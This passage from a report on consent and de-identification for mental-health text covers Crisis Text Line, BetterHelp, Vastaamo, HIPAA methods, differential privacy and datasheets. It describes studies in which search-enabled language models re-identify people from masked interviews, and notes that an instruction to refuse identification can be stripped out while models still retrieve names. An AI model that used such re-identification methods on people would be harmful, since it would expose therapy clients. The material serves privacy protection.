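Counsellors' words are in the data too, and counsellors are much easier to ask for consent. In *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*, Reierson (2024), a former Crisis Text Line volunteer, argues that the charity's volunteers never gave informed consent to research. The charity's chief executive replies that all volunteers accepted policies that disclosed data sharing with researchers. The charity in the worked example can avoid this dispute by asking its counsellors directly.

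### Crisis Text Line and Loris

In 2016 Crisis Text Line's website promised researchers that it would not allow commercial use of its data, "Never ever ever." Reierson found from archived pages that this promise had disappeared by late July 2017. Loris.ai, a for-profit company founded that November, received a licence in January 2018 to use the charity's de-identified conversations. Loris made software to help customer-service staff judge a customer's mood and respond.

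Loris said its AI drew on nearly 200 million messages, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Silicon Republic, summarising an investigation by Politico, reported that the charity owned part of Loris, that Loris had pledged to share some revenue with it, and that the two had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half.

The charity Crisis Text Line said texters had consented because it answered every first message with an automatic reply containing its terms and privacy policy. One of its board members, the technology researcher danah boyd, disagreed. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022) wrote, "A ToS is not consent." boyd had told colleagues to assume that nobody read the terms of service (ToS).

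boyd's account also explains how the data came to be used so far from its original purpose. The charity first stored conversations so that counsellors could hand them over and supervisors could review them. It then used them to train counsellors and to rank the queue, and later let selected researchers study them. boyd thought it would have been unethical not to use past conversations to improve counsellor training. That is a strong argument for uses that help the next person who texts. It doesn't stretch to customer-service software.

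Some board members approved Loris because they hoped the stake would earn money for the charity, which needed income and had refused offers to buy its data outright. boyd hoped that wider training in empathy would reduce the need for a crisis line, but later regretted the vote.

Politico published its story on 28 January 2022. Three days later, Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) announced that the charity had ended the data sharing and had asked Loris to delete the data it had received. The charity stressed that the data were anonymised and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. It added a short summary to its terms and promised to improve its consent process.

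Even if the anonymisation was perfect, it only protected texters from being identified. They had not agreed to help build a commercial product. The privacy group EPIC (2022), which had earlier praised the charity's data practices, said that no scrubbing technique or statement in the terms could fix this. Eysenbach (2025), in the journal editorial *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, is more sympathetic to sharing de-identified data with academics when review boards assess the risk. But Eysenbach thinks the charity's main mistake may have been to promise no commercial sharing and then assume that people who accepted research would accept commercial sharing too.

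Trujillo (2025), the charity's current chief executive, writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the charity made no financial gain, cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and required it to return or delete the data. A review board has overseen the charity's own research since 2023, and texters can have their data deleted by sending the word DELETE. But people still have to accept the privacy policy before they can use the service, so the charity still asks for consent during a crisis, when people are poorly placed to give it.

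None of these statements explains what happened to any models Loris had already trained. Loris told Politico that its AI had since "evolved" to include other business data. Deleting the transcripts would not have removed what the software had learned from them.

The UK text line Shout, which uses Crisis Text Line's software, told the BBC that none of its data went to Loris. Its contract let the US charity use the data only to provide and improve the technology for Shout. A limit in a contract protects people better than a promise on a web page, which the organisation can change without telling them.

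### BetterHelp's broken promise

BetterHelp asked new customers to fill in a questionnaire that covered depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and told them their information would "stay private between you and your counselor", according to the FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023). The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. In one case, the FTC alleged, it used the email addresses of people who had previously been in therapy so that Facebook could target adverts at similar people. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp didn't limit what the recipients could do with the information, so they could use it for their own research and development.

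The FTC finalised the order in July 2023. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds, stop sharing health data for advertising, and tell the recipients to delete what it had sent without consent. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations. BetterHelp says it never gave advertisers members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about email addresses and intake answers. Even without a name, an email address can reveal that a particular person has sought therapy.

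The order is a good model for telling people who will receive their data, but a weaker one for AI training. BetterHelp needs express consent before it gives personal data to a "third party", but that term excludes organisations that use the data only for certain internal research to develop BetterHelp's own products. The company might therefore be able to train a model on customers' data without this consent. The charity should ask about training even if no data leave its control.

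### Two research routes in 2026

Researchers who want private clinical conversations can recruit people for a study or use a collection that somebody else has already de-identified. For example, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, trained models to recognise people at high risk of psychosis, using interviews from the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia study (AMP-SCZ), which recruits people at clinics in several countries. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, instead used therapy transcripts from Alexander Street, a supplier of academic material, to study how therapists' empathy relates to what clients disclose.

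| | Fong and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 943 interviews with 581 people aged 12–30 | 1,610 therapy sessions with 37 clients |
| Consent | Informed consent for research | Not mentioned in the ethics statement |
| Ethics review | Boards approved recruitment and consent | None, as the team judged that it was not human-subjects research |
| Terms of access | Data use agreement | Licence for non-commercial use |
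| Role of language models | Trained on the interviews | Scored the transcripts without training on them |

Chen and colleagues' decision not to seek review fits US rules, since they had no access to identifiers and no contact with the clients. But their reasons don't show that the 37 clients agreed to this research, which is probably what the clients would care about most. The licence and copyright law determine what the publisher allows, and de-identification reduces the chance that someone recognises a client. The records are also unusually detailed, with an average of more than 40 sessions per client on subjects that include childhood trauma and sexual abuse.

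The team also sent text to a commercial AI service. The team says the provider doesn't train on data submitted this way, which is an important protection, but the provider still receives the transcripts.

The AMP-SCZ route is better because participants knew they were taking part in research and review boards examined how they were recruited. But it is slow and expensive, and consent to a research study doesn't cover using the resulting tool in ordinary care, so Fong and colleagues are designing new consent procedures for that stage with patients and clinicians.

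### Conversations with chatbots

Consumer chatbots mostly handle consent through account settings. In 2025 OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned this off. That year Anthropic began asking consumer users of its chatbot, Claude, whether it could train on their chats, and it kept data for up to five years if they agreed. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default.

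A single setting for all conversations is a poor way to get consent for health data. Someone may leave it on while asking about recipes and then describe a suicide attempt months later. Asking again when a conversation turns to mental health would interrupt someone in distress with a privacy question, so it would be better to leave such conversations out of training unless the person agrees afterwards. Companies often revise their terms, so the charity should check them before using any outside model and write the limits into its contract.

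### Wording for the 3,000 chats

The charity should contact only people who have agreed to follow-up messages. An unexpected text could reveal to someone else in the household that a person had used a crisis line. Some texters may have died, and a relative may now have the phone.

The message itself should be short and discreet, with a link to a page such as this:

> You contacted us for support and said we could get in touch. May a research team use a copy of your conversation? We are asking everyone who agreed to be contacted, whatever they talked about. When we are busy, people in danger sometimes wait too long. We want to build a computer program that estimates how urgent a message is, including whether the person may be thinking about suicide, to help counsellors decide whom to answer first. It would learn from conversations like yours. It will make mistakes, and it will not write replies.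 We will remove names, phone numbers and other details about you and anyone you mentioned, but we can't promise that nobody could ever recognise you. Only named researchers at the university, who have signed a confidentiality agreement, will read the conversation. We will not send it to an outside AI company, sell it or give it to a business. If a business wants to use the program, we will ask you again. Unless you say yes, that business will only get a version that has not learned from your conversation. You can change your mind at any time by texting the word REMOVE, and we will delete the research copy. If you do this before 1 March, the program will not learn from your conversation. After that date it will already have learned from it, but we rebuild the program every year and will leave your conversation out of the next version. You will get the same help from us whether you say yes,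 say no or don't reply, and your counsellor will not know your answer. If you don't reply, we will not use your conversation. You can only take part if you are 18 or over.

The consent page should have equally prominent yes and no buttons, a separate question about quoting reworded extracts, and a way to reach a counsellor. People who have used the charity should test the wording first.

To keep these promises, the charity must record which chats went into each version of the model, include the same limits in its contract with the university, and pay for the yearly rebuild.

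The team will probably get far fewer than 3,000 chats. If one person in ten agreed, it would have 300, of which about 44 would be higher risk at SafeUT's rate. That might be enough for a first check of the model but is too few to train it. People who were most unwell may also be less likely to reply, which would bias the sample.

The team could ask new texters for permission a few days after their conversations end, and build up a larger set of chats over time. It could also ask the ethics review board to waive consent for the remaining past chats, if the law allows. With a waiver, it would need the same kind of notice and opt-out as for the forum posts, and should not describe those texters as having consented.

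## Removing identities from mental-health text

The charity promises on its consent page to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details, but warns that somebody might still recognise the texter. That risk depends on the method the team uses. The main options, from weakest to strongest, are deleting a fixed list of identifiers, masking names with software, rewriting the story, generating synthetic dialogues, and training with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person. The order is rough because the first four methods change the text, while differential privacy protects only the finished model.

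### The Vastaamo breach

In November 2018 an intruder broke into the systems of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and downloaded its patient database. Details of about 33,000 patients later appeared online, and victims received ransom demands that threatened to spread records of their therapy visits.

Finnish courts convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the break-in, the extortion and the publication of private information. In February 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal raised the sentence to six years and 11 months. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused leave to appeal on 13 July, which made the sentence final. Kivimäki had been free since the previous autumn, pending the appeal court's decision. By the day of the ruling, police had issued a wanted notice, and the defence lawyer believed Kivimäki was abroad.

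Vastaamo victims receive only €1,000 to €2,000 for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their therapy records were, as Piiroinen reported in *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* (2026). Some had to go to court to get that much, and Finland's Insurance Court raised the awards of 11 victims in June, according to Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026).

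The Vastaamo database stolen in 2018 identified its patients, so the thief didn't have to work out who they were. De-identifying the records would have made the extortion much harder. It would be a weaker defence today, because language models that can search the web can do some of the work of re-identifying patients.

### Deleting a list of identifiers

HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two ways healthcare providers can de-identify records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

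Under Safe Harbor, the provider deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, every part of a date except the year, and most places smaller than a state. The list also covers the patient's relatives, employers and household members, as Henry (2024) notes in *HIPAA De-Identification Guide*. The provider must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

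Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is very small, even if the recipient combines the records with other available information. The expert must document the reasoning.

Safe Harbor is easier to apply to tables than to narrative text. Staff can quickly delete a column of birth dates, but in a therapy note they have to find every date, nickname and workplace in running text. The last item on Safe Harbor's list is a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic. It could arguably cover an unusual life story, but staff have to read the notes closely to apply it. Expert Determination can deal with life stories in principle, but an expert who does it properly now has to consider that a recipient could use a search-enabled language model to identify patients.

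Data that pass either test lose the protection of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, according to TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, and a legal commentary on Mondaq adds that the provider needn't make recipients sign a data use agreement. A list of 18 items is a weak basis for removing these safeguards.

HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't cover the 20,000 forum posts and may not cover a free text line. Under the GDPR, text is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost and the technology available. Because technology improves, text that was anonymous in 2020 may not be now.

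### What masking leaves behind

Masking software uses named-entity recognition, a technique for finding names, places, dates and organisations in text, and replaces each one with a placeholder. Suppose it has processed this invented message to the charity, with placeholders in capitals:

> I taught chemistry at SCHOOL in TOWN until the fire in the lab. My twin brother NAME had drowned a few weeks earlier, just before his wedding, and I shouldn't have been at work. The inquiry cleared me but nobody there really spoke to me again. I drive the mobile library now. Most nights I park by the harbour and think about not going home.

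The software has worked as intended, but the message still points to one person. A country may have tens of thousands of chemistry teachers, but only a few will have had a lab fire serious enough for an inquiry, and probably only one had also just lost a twin. Local newspapers would have covered both the fire and the drowning, so a stranger could find the teacher by searching. A former colleague wouldn't need to search, and would learn from the message's last sentence that the teacher may be suicidal.

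Deleting the fire, the twin and the library would fix this, but a counsellor judging risk would want to know about the bereavement and the isolation. In mental-health text, details that identify a person are often clinically relevant too.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often language models can identify people from this kind of detail. They started with 822 people who had disclosed their identity on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work. For each person, a model wrote a synthetic interview about using AI at work, based on the person's real background but without direct identifiers. Human judges did no better than chance at telling 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones.

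Wen and Li then tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular reasoning and search settings, and counted how often each one named the right person. The five best, all with web search, did so 47.0% to 48.3% of the time. In six of the configurations with search, only 18% to 45% of the names the models gave were right, but 89% to 97% of the names they gave with high confidence were right. A wrong name could also harm someone who has never been in therapy by falsely linking them to a therapy transcript.

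The researchers used Presidio, Microsoft's masking software, on 143 interviews that at least one configuration had identified. After masking, at least one configuration still named the right person in 85.3% of them. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because phrases that describe a job, a project and a period of time contain few names. Average accuracy across 12 configurations fell from 75.1% to 62.0% after masking. Paraphrasing the masked text reduced it to 45.9%, and replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%.

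A system instruction telling the models not to identify anyone cut accuracy to 21.6%, the largest drop. But the instruction offers no protection if the user removes it, and the models had often retrieved the person's name before declining to give it.

Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews from those that models could already identify, so the 85.3% figure does not apply to transcripts in general. All 822 subjects had public web pages, and the interviews concerned work. The same researchers verified 43 matches (3.4%) among 1,250 real interviews with professionals, which Anthropic had published after removing identifiers. The rate for therapy clients is unknown. It could be lower, because many clients have little about them online, or higher, because people disclose far more in therapy than in an interview about software. Neither figure includes the risk that relatives or colleagues will recognise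 a story without searching.

Wen and Li also summarise a 2026 study by Simon Lermen and colleagues, who used language models to link accounts on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum, to real people at large scale and with high precision. One forum post may reveal little, but all the posts from one account can reveal a lot about the writer's life, so a dataset that keeps each person's posts together is much riskier than one that keeps them apart.

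### Rewriting the story

Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, tried to change a patient's life story without changing the illness. They used 90 psychiatric cases from a published teaching collection, and their system handles each one in three steps:

1. A language model turns the case into a graph, a network in which the points are symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and past illnesses. Links record, for example, which drug treated which condition. Dates become distances from the clinic visit.
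2. The system changes the patient's age, sex, ethnicity, occupation and test scores within limits that keep the diagnosis possible. It also rewrites the situation, thought, emotion and behaviour around each symptom. The order of events and the links stay fixed.
3. The model writes a new narrative from the altered graph.

For comparison, the same model rewrote each case without a graph, following instructions to keep the clinical findings, change the personal details and then check its own draft.

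Five psychiatrists read original cases and both rewritten versions, and rated the risk of re-identification from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant that someone who knew the patient might suspect who it was. Across 50 ratings, the graph method averaged 1.54 and plain rewriting averaged 2.80. No graph version scored above 3. Plain rewriting tended to preserve the sequence of events. In one depression case it kept the order of drugs, the doses and a side effect, and one psychiatrist called the result "more of a paraphrase".

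GPT-5, playing someone who knew the patient, rated all 90 cases and found a much smaller gap than the psychiatrists did, 1.66 against 1.99. The psychiatrists' ratings may therefore overstate the graph's benefit, though both sets of ratings favour it.

The graph versions probably lost a modest amount of diagnostic detail. The psychiatrists judged the correct diagnosis consistent with the text for 90% of graph versions, against 96% for the originals and for plain rewrites. When GPT-5 named the diagnoses itself, it scored 0.567 out of 1 on the graph versions, 0.644 on the originals and 0.662 on plain rewrites. Lim and Kim conclude that the method preserves diagnostic usability, because no two versions differed significantly. But an overall test on the GPT-5 scores found a significant difference among the three, and the psychiatrists assessed diagnosis on only ten cases.

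Some patients were still recognisable by their illness, whatever the system changed. Two psychiatrists gave one case a 3 because it involved Lyme disease, which is rare enough in psychiatry that clinicians would remember the patient for it. A patient with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder was also still recognisable, because most of the story was about cleaning rituals.

Two gaps in the study matter for the charity. Lim and Kim did not test whether a search-enabled model could identify people from the rewritten cases, and they checked diagnoses but not suicide risk. Rewriting a thought or behaviour could move a message up or down the Columbia scale without changing the diagnosis.

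Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tested defences against models that can search. They took 53 of the real Anthropic interviews in which a search-enabled model had already identified the interviewee, applied several defences, and had three models try again. Their own method, AURA, finds and masks details that could identify the particular interviewee, generates several replacements and keeps the version that leaks least. To measure what survived, they counted the pairs of facts a judge model could still recover, each linking something about the interviewee to something the interviewee said.

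| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 (range over three models) | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed kinds of detail | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
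| Word-by-word random replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The detailed instructions made plain rewriting less private, probably because they told the model what to preserve. AURA with details chosen for each interview best balances privacy and retained content, but it loses a quarter of the content, which is a lot, and its protection is not guaranteed against stronger models.

AURA also has a drawback for crisis chats, because it chooses the risky details by giving the transcript to a model with web search. The charity has promised not to send conversations to an outside AI company, and even a locally run model would send texters' details out in its search queries. The version with eight fixed kinds of detail, such as age, location and occupation, avoids this problem but protects texters less.

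### Synthetic dialogues

How much a synthetic dialogue protects patients depends on what went into it. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PSY-STEP*, generated 6,425 therapy dialogues from negative thoughts that crowd workers had written for made-up characters, so no client's story was at risk. But they trace the problems described in other counselling datasets to online forums or, for Psych8k, to counselling records. Psych8k, which is openly available, consists of real sessions that GPT-4 rewrote, so it raises the same questions as any other rewritten transcript about consent and whether clients could be recognised.

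Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, generated therapy dialogues from the questionnaire scores and background facts of 2,090 real people, some with depression and some without. One model played the client and another the therapist. The terms of the data barred outside services, so they ran everything on their own machines. They then trained smaller models on the dialogues. Therapists preferred these models to other mental-health models, but ordinary untuned models did better on standard tests.

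The dialogues contain none of the participants' own words because the inputs included none. But the inputs did include age, education, employment, number of children and the age when depression began, so a dialogue that repeats enough of these details could still describe a real participant.

The other weakness of synthetic text is that it can be unrealistic. For *LONGCOUNSEL-8* (2026), Li, He and Wu generated 7,749 courses of five counselling sessions, with client profiles from real cases and depression scores from real longitudinal data. A GPT-5.4 judge told excerpts from their two larger sets apart from real counselling with 69% and 74% accuracy, against 83% for two older synthetic collections. Guessing would give 50%, so the difference is still detectable, and they state that their checks don't establish clinical validity. Their depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, also omits the question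 about thoughts of self-harm, so a model trained on these sessions to follow depression would have no labels for those thoughts, which are the charity's main concern.

Synthetic labels can look more reliable than they are. If a generator receives a severity score and writes a fictional client to match, the label is correct by design, but a classifier trained on it learns how the generator portrays that severity. Real texters may joke, change the subject or mention suicide only in their last message. The generator can also pass on its biases about who gets depressed and why.

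Synthetic text may still be useful as a supplement. Vu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ghanadian and colleagues in which synthetic examples of suicidal thinking worked well as the only training data and better when combined with 30% real data. A team that tries this should test the model only on real messages.

### What a trained model can reveal

A model may reveal parts of its training data even if nobody steals the dataset, because language models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, some with names and phone numbers. Larger models memorise more, as do models trained on the same text many times, which is common when the dataset is small.

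A model can also identify people from what it learned in training, without repeating the training text. In Wen and Li's experiment, three models whose weights anyone can download named the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews without searching the web, because their training had included public information about those people. Someone who stole interviews could run such a model on a private computer, where no company could refuse the request.

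The charity's classifier produces a risk score rather than text, so it can't repeat a chat word for word, but its scores may still reveal whether a chat was in its training set. Models often give more confident scores to examples they were trained on, so someone who already has a copy of a conversation, perhaps from a partner's phone, could use the scores to test whether the charity trained on it. The risk is greater if the team copies the Utah researchers and first trains a model to predict words in a large body of chats. That intermediate model has learned the wording of the chats and should never leave the charity.

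Differential privacy limits all of these leaks at once. The formal condition is:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

M is a randomised training procedure. D and D′ are any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and S is any set of possible trained models. The condition requires the probability of any given result to be almost the same with or without that person's data.

In differential privacy, epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0 the person's data make no difference, and the model can learn nothing from the dataset. At ε = 1 the data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000 times. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding this limit, and should be far less than one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

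Suppose an ex-partner thinks there is a 1% chance that someone's chat was in the training set. If we ignore δ, studying the model could raise that to at most about 2.7% with ε = 1, or about 97% with ε = 8. Real attacks usually fall far short of these limits, but a team that reports ε = 8 shouldn't describe it as a strong guarantee.

Training usually meets the condition as follows:

1. For each example, the software calculates how that example would change the model.
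2. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no example can have too much influence.
3. It adds the changes together with random noise in proportion to that fixed size.
4. It keeps a running total of ε and stops when the total reaches the team's limit.

The noise added for differential privacy has little effect with a million examples but can obscure the patterns in a few hundred. It also hides whatever only a few people say, which in crisis chats may include unusual ways of asking for help. The strength of the guarantee depends on whether it covers each chat or each person. If it covers each chat, someone with five chats in the data has a privacy-loss limit of 5ε rather than ε.

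The last row of the AURA table also uses differential privacy, but to rewrite text. Its ε of 10 applies to each word or part of a word, so the total for a long transcript is very large, and the figure isn't comparable with an ε for training. Still, the rewritten text was too unreadable for the judge to recover anything. At ε = 140, the method kept 59.3% of the content and the three models identified 4 to 10 people.

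Differential privacy in training does nothing for the stored chats. An intruder who copied them would have them in full, as at Vastaamo.

### Quoting posts

Quoting posts in published research can also lead readers to the people who wrote them. In a 2018 review of health studies that used Twitter, John Ayers and colleagues found that 72% of the papers quoted at least one tweet, and that searching for the quoted words led to a participant 84% of the time. Someone who posted under a pseudonym may be easy to name once a reader has the account and its history.

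A search for the exact words won't find the source of a paraphrase, but a search for the meaning can, and the paraphrase still contains the facts. In Wen and Li's tests, several models still identified about two-thirds of the interviewees after masking and paraphrasing. For a suicide forum, researchers should therefore use invented examples, as Benton and colleagues suggest, rather than paraphrases, and say that they invented them. If a real post is essential, they should ask its author for permission.

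### A method for the charity's project

No single method is enough here, and the chats and the posts need different treatment.

For the chats, the best choice is masking followed by editing by hand. If about 300 texters agree, editing at ten minutes a chat will take 50 hours, which is manageable. The consent page says only named university researchers will read a conversation, so one of them should do the editing on the charity's own computers before any copy goes to the university. The researcher runs the masking software, checks for anything it missed, and then makes the life story less specific. For example, "My twin drowned just ahead of his wedding" could become "my brother died suddenly". The software can't do this last step reliably, because deciding which details matter to the risk takes judgement.

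A counsellor who didn't take the original chats should then grade a sample of them before and after editing, without knowing which versions were edited. If the grades often change, the editing has removed too much. The consent page needs a line about this check, since it doesn't name counsellors among the people who will read the chats.

The team shouldn't use a graph method like Anonpsy for training until somebody has shown that it preserves risk grades. The method could help the team write examples for a publication or a training course. Synthetic chats are suitable for testing the software and practising annotation before anyone opens a real conversation.

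Under the protocol from Benton and colleagues, the team already removes usernames from the 20,000 forum posts and stores the risk grades separately. It should also remove links and names, prevent anyone from connecting posts by the same person, and not release the text. The separate storage matters most, because someone who stole only the posts could still find many of the originals but would not have the risk grades. Editing the posts by hand would take too long and achieve less, because the originals are still online.

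With 300 chats, differential privacy would probably ruin the model. The team should instead keep the model on the charity's systems and let counsellors see only the ranking. That protection ends if the company gets a copy, so before sharing one, the team should train a separate version on the forum posts alone, with differential privacy, and publish ε, δ and whether the guarantee covers a post or a person. If that version performs too badly to be useful, the company should not get the model.

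The charity also has to guard the file that links chats to phone numbers, which it needs so that texters can withdraw. This is the only file that would let a thief connect the chats to the people who wrote them, as the Vastaamo intruder could with therapy records. The charity should keep it encrypted and separate from the chats, give access to as few people as possible, and destroy it when it deletes the research copies.

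## Datasheets and terms of access

The project now has up to 20,000 forum posts without usernames and perhaps 300 chats that a researcher has edited by hand. Anyone who opens those files in two years will see only text and grades, and won't know that the forum carried an opt-out notice, that the chats exclude anyone under 18, or that the texters agreed to only one use. A datasheet keeps that information with the data. Terms of access specify who can get the data and what they may do with them.

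### Three ways to document a dataset

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018 and published in its final version in 2021. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet giving its operating limits, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no standard equivalent, so people trained models on datasets without knowing who had made them or what was missing. A datasheet consists of answers to questions in seven groups, which run from why the dataset was made to how it is maintained. Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read the questions before collecting any data, and to answer them themselves rather than automate the answers, because much of the benefit comes from thinking about them.

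Emily Bender and Batya Friedman published data statements in the same year, for language data only. These focus less on process and more on people, recording which variety of a language the text is in, who wrote it, who annotated it, and the situation and audience it was written for. Each has a long version and a summary of 60 to 100 words, which should appear in every paper that uses the dataset. The summary is a good idea because readers rarely look up a dataset's documentation.

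Healthsheet, which Negar Rostamzadeh and colleagues published in 2022, adapts the datasheet to health data. They interviewed people who work with such data and tried the questions on three public datasets: hospital records, clinical trial data and measurements from smartphones. It has more questions than the original datasheet about versions, who was able to take part, and how subjective the labels are. But all three datasets were structured, so it includes little about problems that come with free text, such as a story that identifies its author or describes a relative.

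The seven sections of Gebru et al.'s "Datasheets for Datasets" are the best framework for documenting mental-health text. The team should add the questions about audience and annotators from data statements, and the questions about labels and versions from Healthsheet.

### What mental-health text adds to the seven parts

The motivation section of a datasheet records why someone made the dataset, who they were and who paid for it. For mental-health text, it should also record why people wrote it. Someone who posts on a suicide forum, for example, wants a reply from people who have felt the same way. The more the dataset's purpose differs from the writers' purpose, the stronger the other safeguards need to be.

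The composition section of a datasheet covers what the dataset contains, how much of it there is, what is missing, and whether it could upset a reader or identify someone. Mistakes here spread to later papers. *PsyGUARD* (Qiu, Ma and Lan, 2024) introduced PsySUICIDE, a Chinese dataset of 14,800 texts for detecting suicidal thoughts in online counselling. Only 3,800 of the texts came from social media. Another 3,000 came from real conversations between counsellors and clients, 4,000 from real people's conversations with a chatbot, and 4,000 from SmileChat, a collection that ChatGPT produced by expanding real questions and answers into dialogues. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) listed PsySUICIDE as 15,010 posts from the social network Weibo. That number is a count of labels, since some texts have more than one. The error about the source matters more, because readers would think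 that people had published all of these texts themselves, when a fifth came from counselling.

The composition part should also give a count for each risk grade. PsySUICIDE has only 22 examples of people preparing for suicide and reserves a tenth of its data for testing, so a detector's score on that category depends on about two texts. The composition part should also record whether the texts describe suicide methods, since that affects who should read them and whether anyone should train a chatbot on them. About 26% of the chat segments in SuiChat-CN, which come from public Telegram groups about suicide, belong to a class labelled "Methods" in the dataset's statistics.

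The collection part of a datasheet covers how the makers got the text, whether people knew and agreed, and who did the work and for what pay. Qiu and colleagues describe their workers and pay in unusual detail. Three psychology undergraduates labelled the texts for 300 yuan a day, against a local average of 250, and counsellors interviewed them before, during and after the work to check that it wasn't harming them. Where the text comes from people in crisis, the datasheet should also record whether anyone asked for their consent during the crisis or afterwards.

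The preprocessing section of a datasheet covers cleaning and labelling. It includes a standard question about whether the makers kept the raw data, for example to support uses nobody has thought of yet. Keeping raw data is good practice in most fields, but with counselling chats it is mostly a risk, so the datasheet should give the date when the makers will destroy any copy they hold from before de-identification.

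The sheet should also describe de-identification precisely enough for someone else to check it. Wang and colleagues replaced Telegram user and group IDs with SHA-256 hashes and call the result irreversible. A hash can't be decoded directly, but Telegram IDs are ordinary numbers, so someone could hash every possible ID within hours and look for matches unless the team mixed in a secret value first. A datasheet should say whether it did. It should also record who assigned the labels and whether a model helped. Wang and colleagues describe labels from graduate students in psychology and from a vote among 17 language models, so anyone who receives the data needs to know which kind each segment has.

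The uses part of the datasheet needs the firmest wording. It asks which tasks people should not use the dataset for, and for text with risk grades the answer should name hiring, insurance, credit, policing, immigration and advertising. But a list in a datasheet doesn't bind anyone. Li and colleagues, who generated the LONGCOUNSEL-8 counselling sessions, say that nobody should use a method tested on the sessions to screen or monitor real people without clinical validation. They describe this as guidance, not a condition of the licence, which requires credit and forbids commercial use. A police force could therefore ignore the guidance without breaching the licence. To rule out a use, the makers have to prohibit it in the agreement that recipients sign.

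The distribution section of a datasheet covers who can get a copy and on what terms, and the maintenance section covers who corrects errors, issues new versions and answers questions. For mental-health text, the datasheet should also cover whether recipients may send the text to an outside AI service, and whom the people who wrote it can contact to have their words removed. This contact should be a shared mailbox, because the students and junior researchers who build most datasets soon move on.

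### A datasheet for the project

The datasheet needs separate answers for the posts and the chats, because their authors were told different things and the chat authors agreed individually. The team can't fill in everything yet, and it should leave the gaps visible rather than guess.

| Part | Forum posts | Counselling chats |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | To train a model that ranks the charity's incoming conversations by urgency. Authors were writing to other forum users. | Same purpose. Authors were writing to one counsellor, to get help. |
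| Composition | Up to 20,000 posts, fewer after opt-outs and deletions. Some may describe methods. Ages and backgrounds mostly unknown. | About 300 chats, roughly 44 of them above low risk. Adults only. People who were most unwell are probably under-represented. Some chats mention relatives, who have not consented. |
| Collection | Copied from an open forum. Public notice and opt-out, no individual consent. | Texters agreed on a consent page after their conversations had ended. |
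| Preprocessing | Software removes usernames, names and links. Annotators grade each post on the Columbia scale. Agreement between annotators: not yet known. | A researcher masks names and edits details by hand at the charity. Counsellors graded each chat when it ended. |
| Uses | Only to train and test this model. Never for hiring, insurance, credit, policing, immigration or advertising, or to identify or contact anyone. A business may get a model trained on these posts only after a new notice and opt-out. | Same limits. No business gets a model trained on a chat unless the texter agrees again. |
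| Distribution | No public release. Outside researchers may apply to work on the university's computers. No outside AI services. | Named researchers and one counsellor who checks the editing. No outside AI services. |
| Maintenance | Yearly check for deleted posts. Authors can ask for removal through a shared mailbox by sending a link or the wording. | Texters can text REMOVE at any time. The team rebuilds the model every year without those chats. |

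The yearly check for deleted posts requires the team to keep the address of every post, and an address leads straight to the author. The team should store the addresses in a separate encrypted file, as the charity does with phone numbers. Replies to removal requests should read the same whether or not the team had the post. Otherwise an ex-partner could use the mailbox to find out whether someone's post was in a suicide dataset.

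The team's papers should carry a short data statement, such as:

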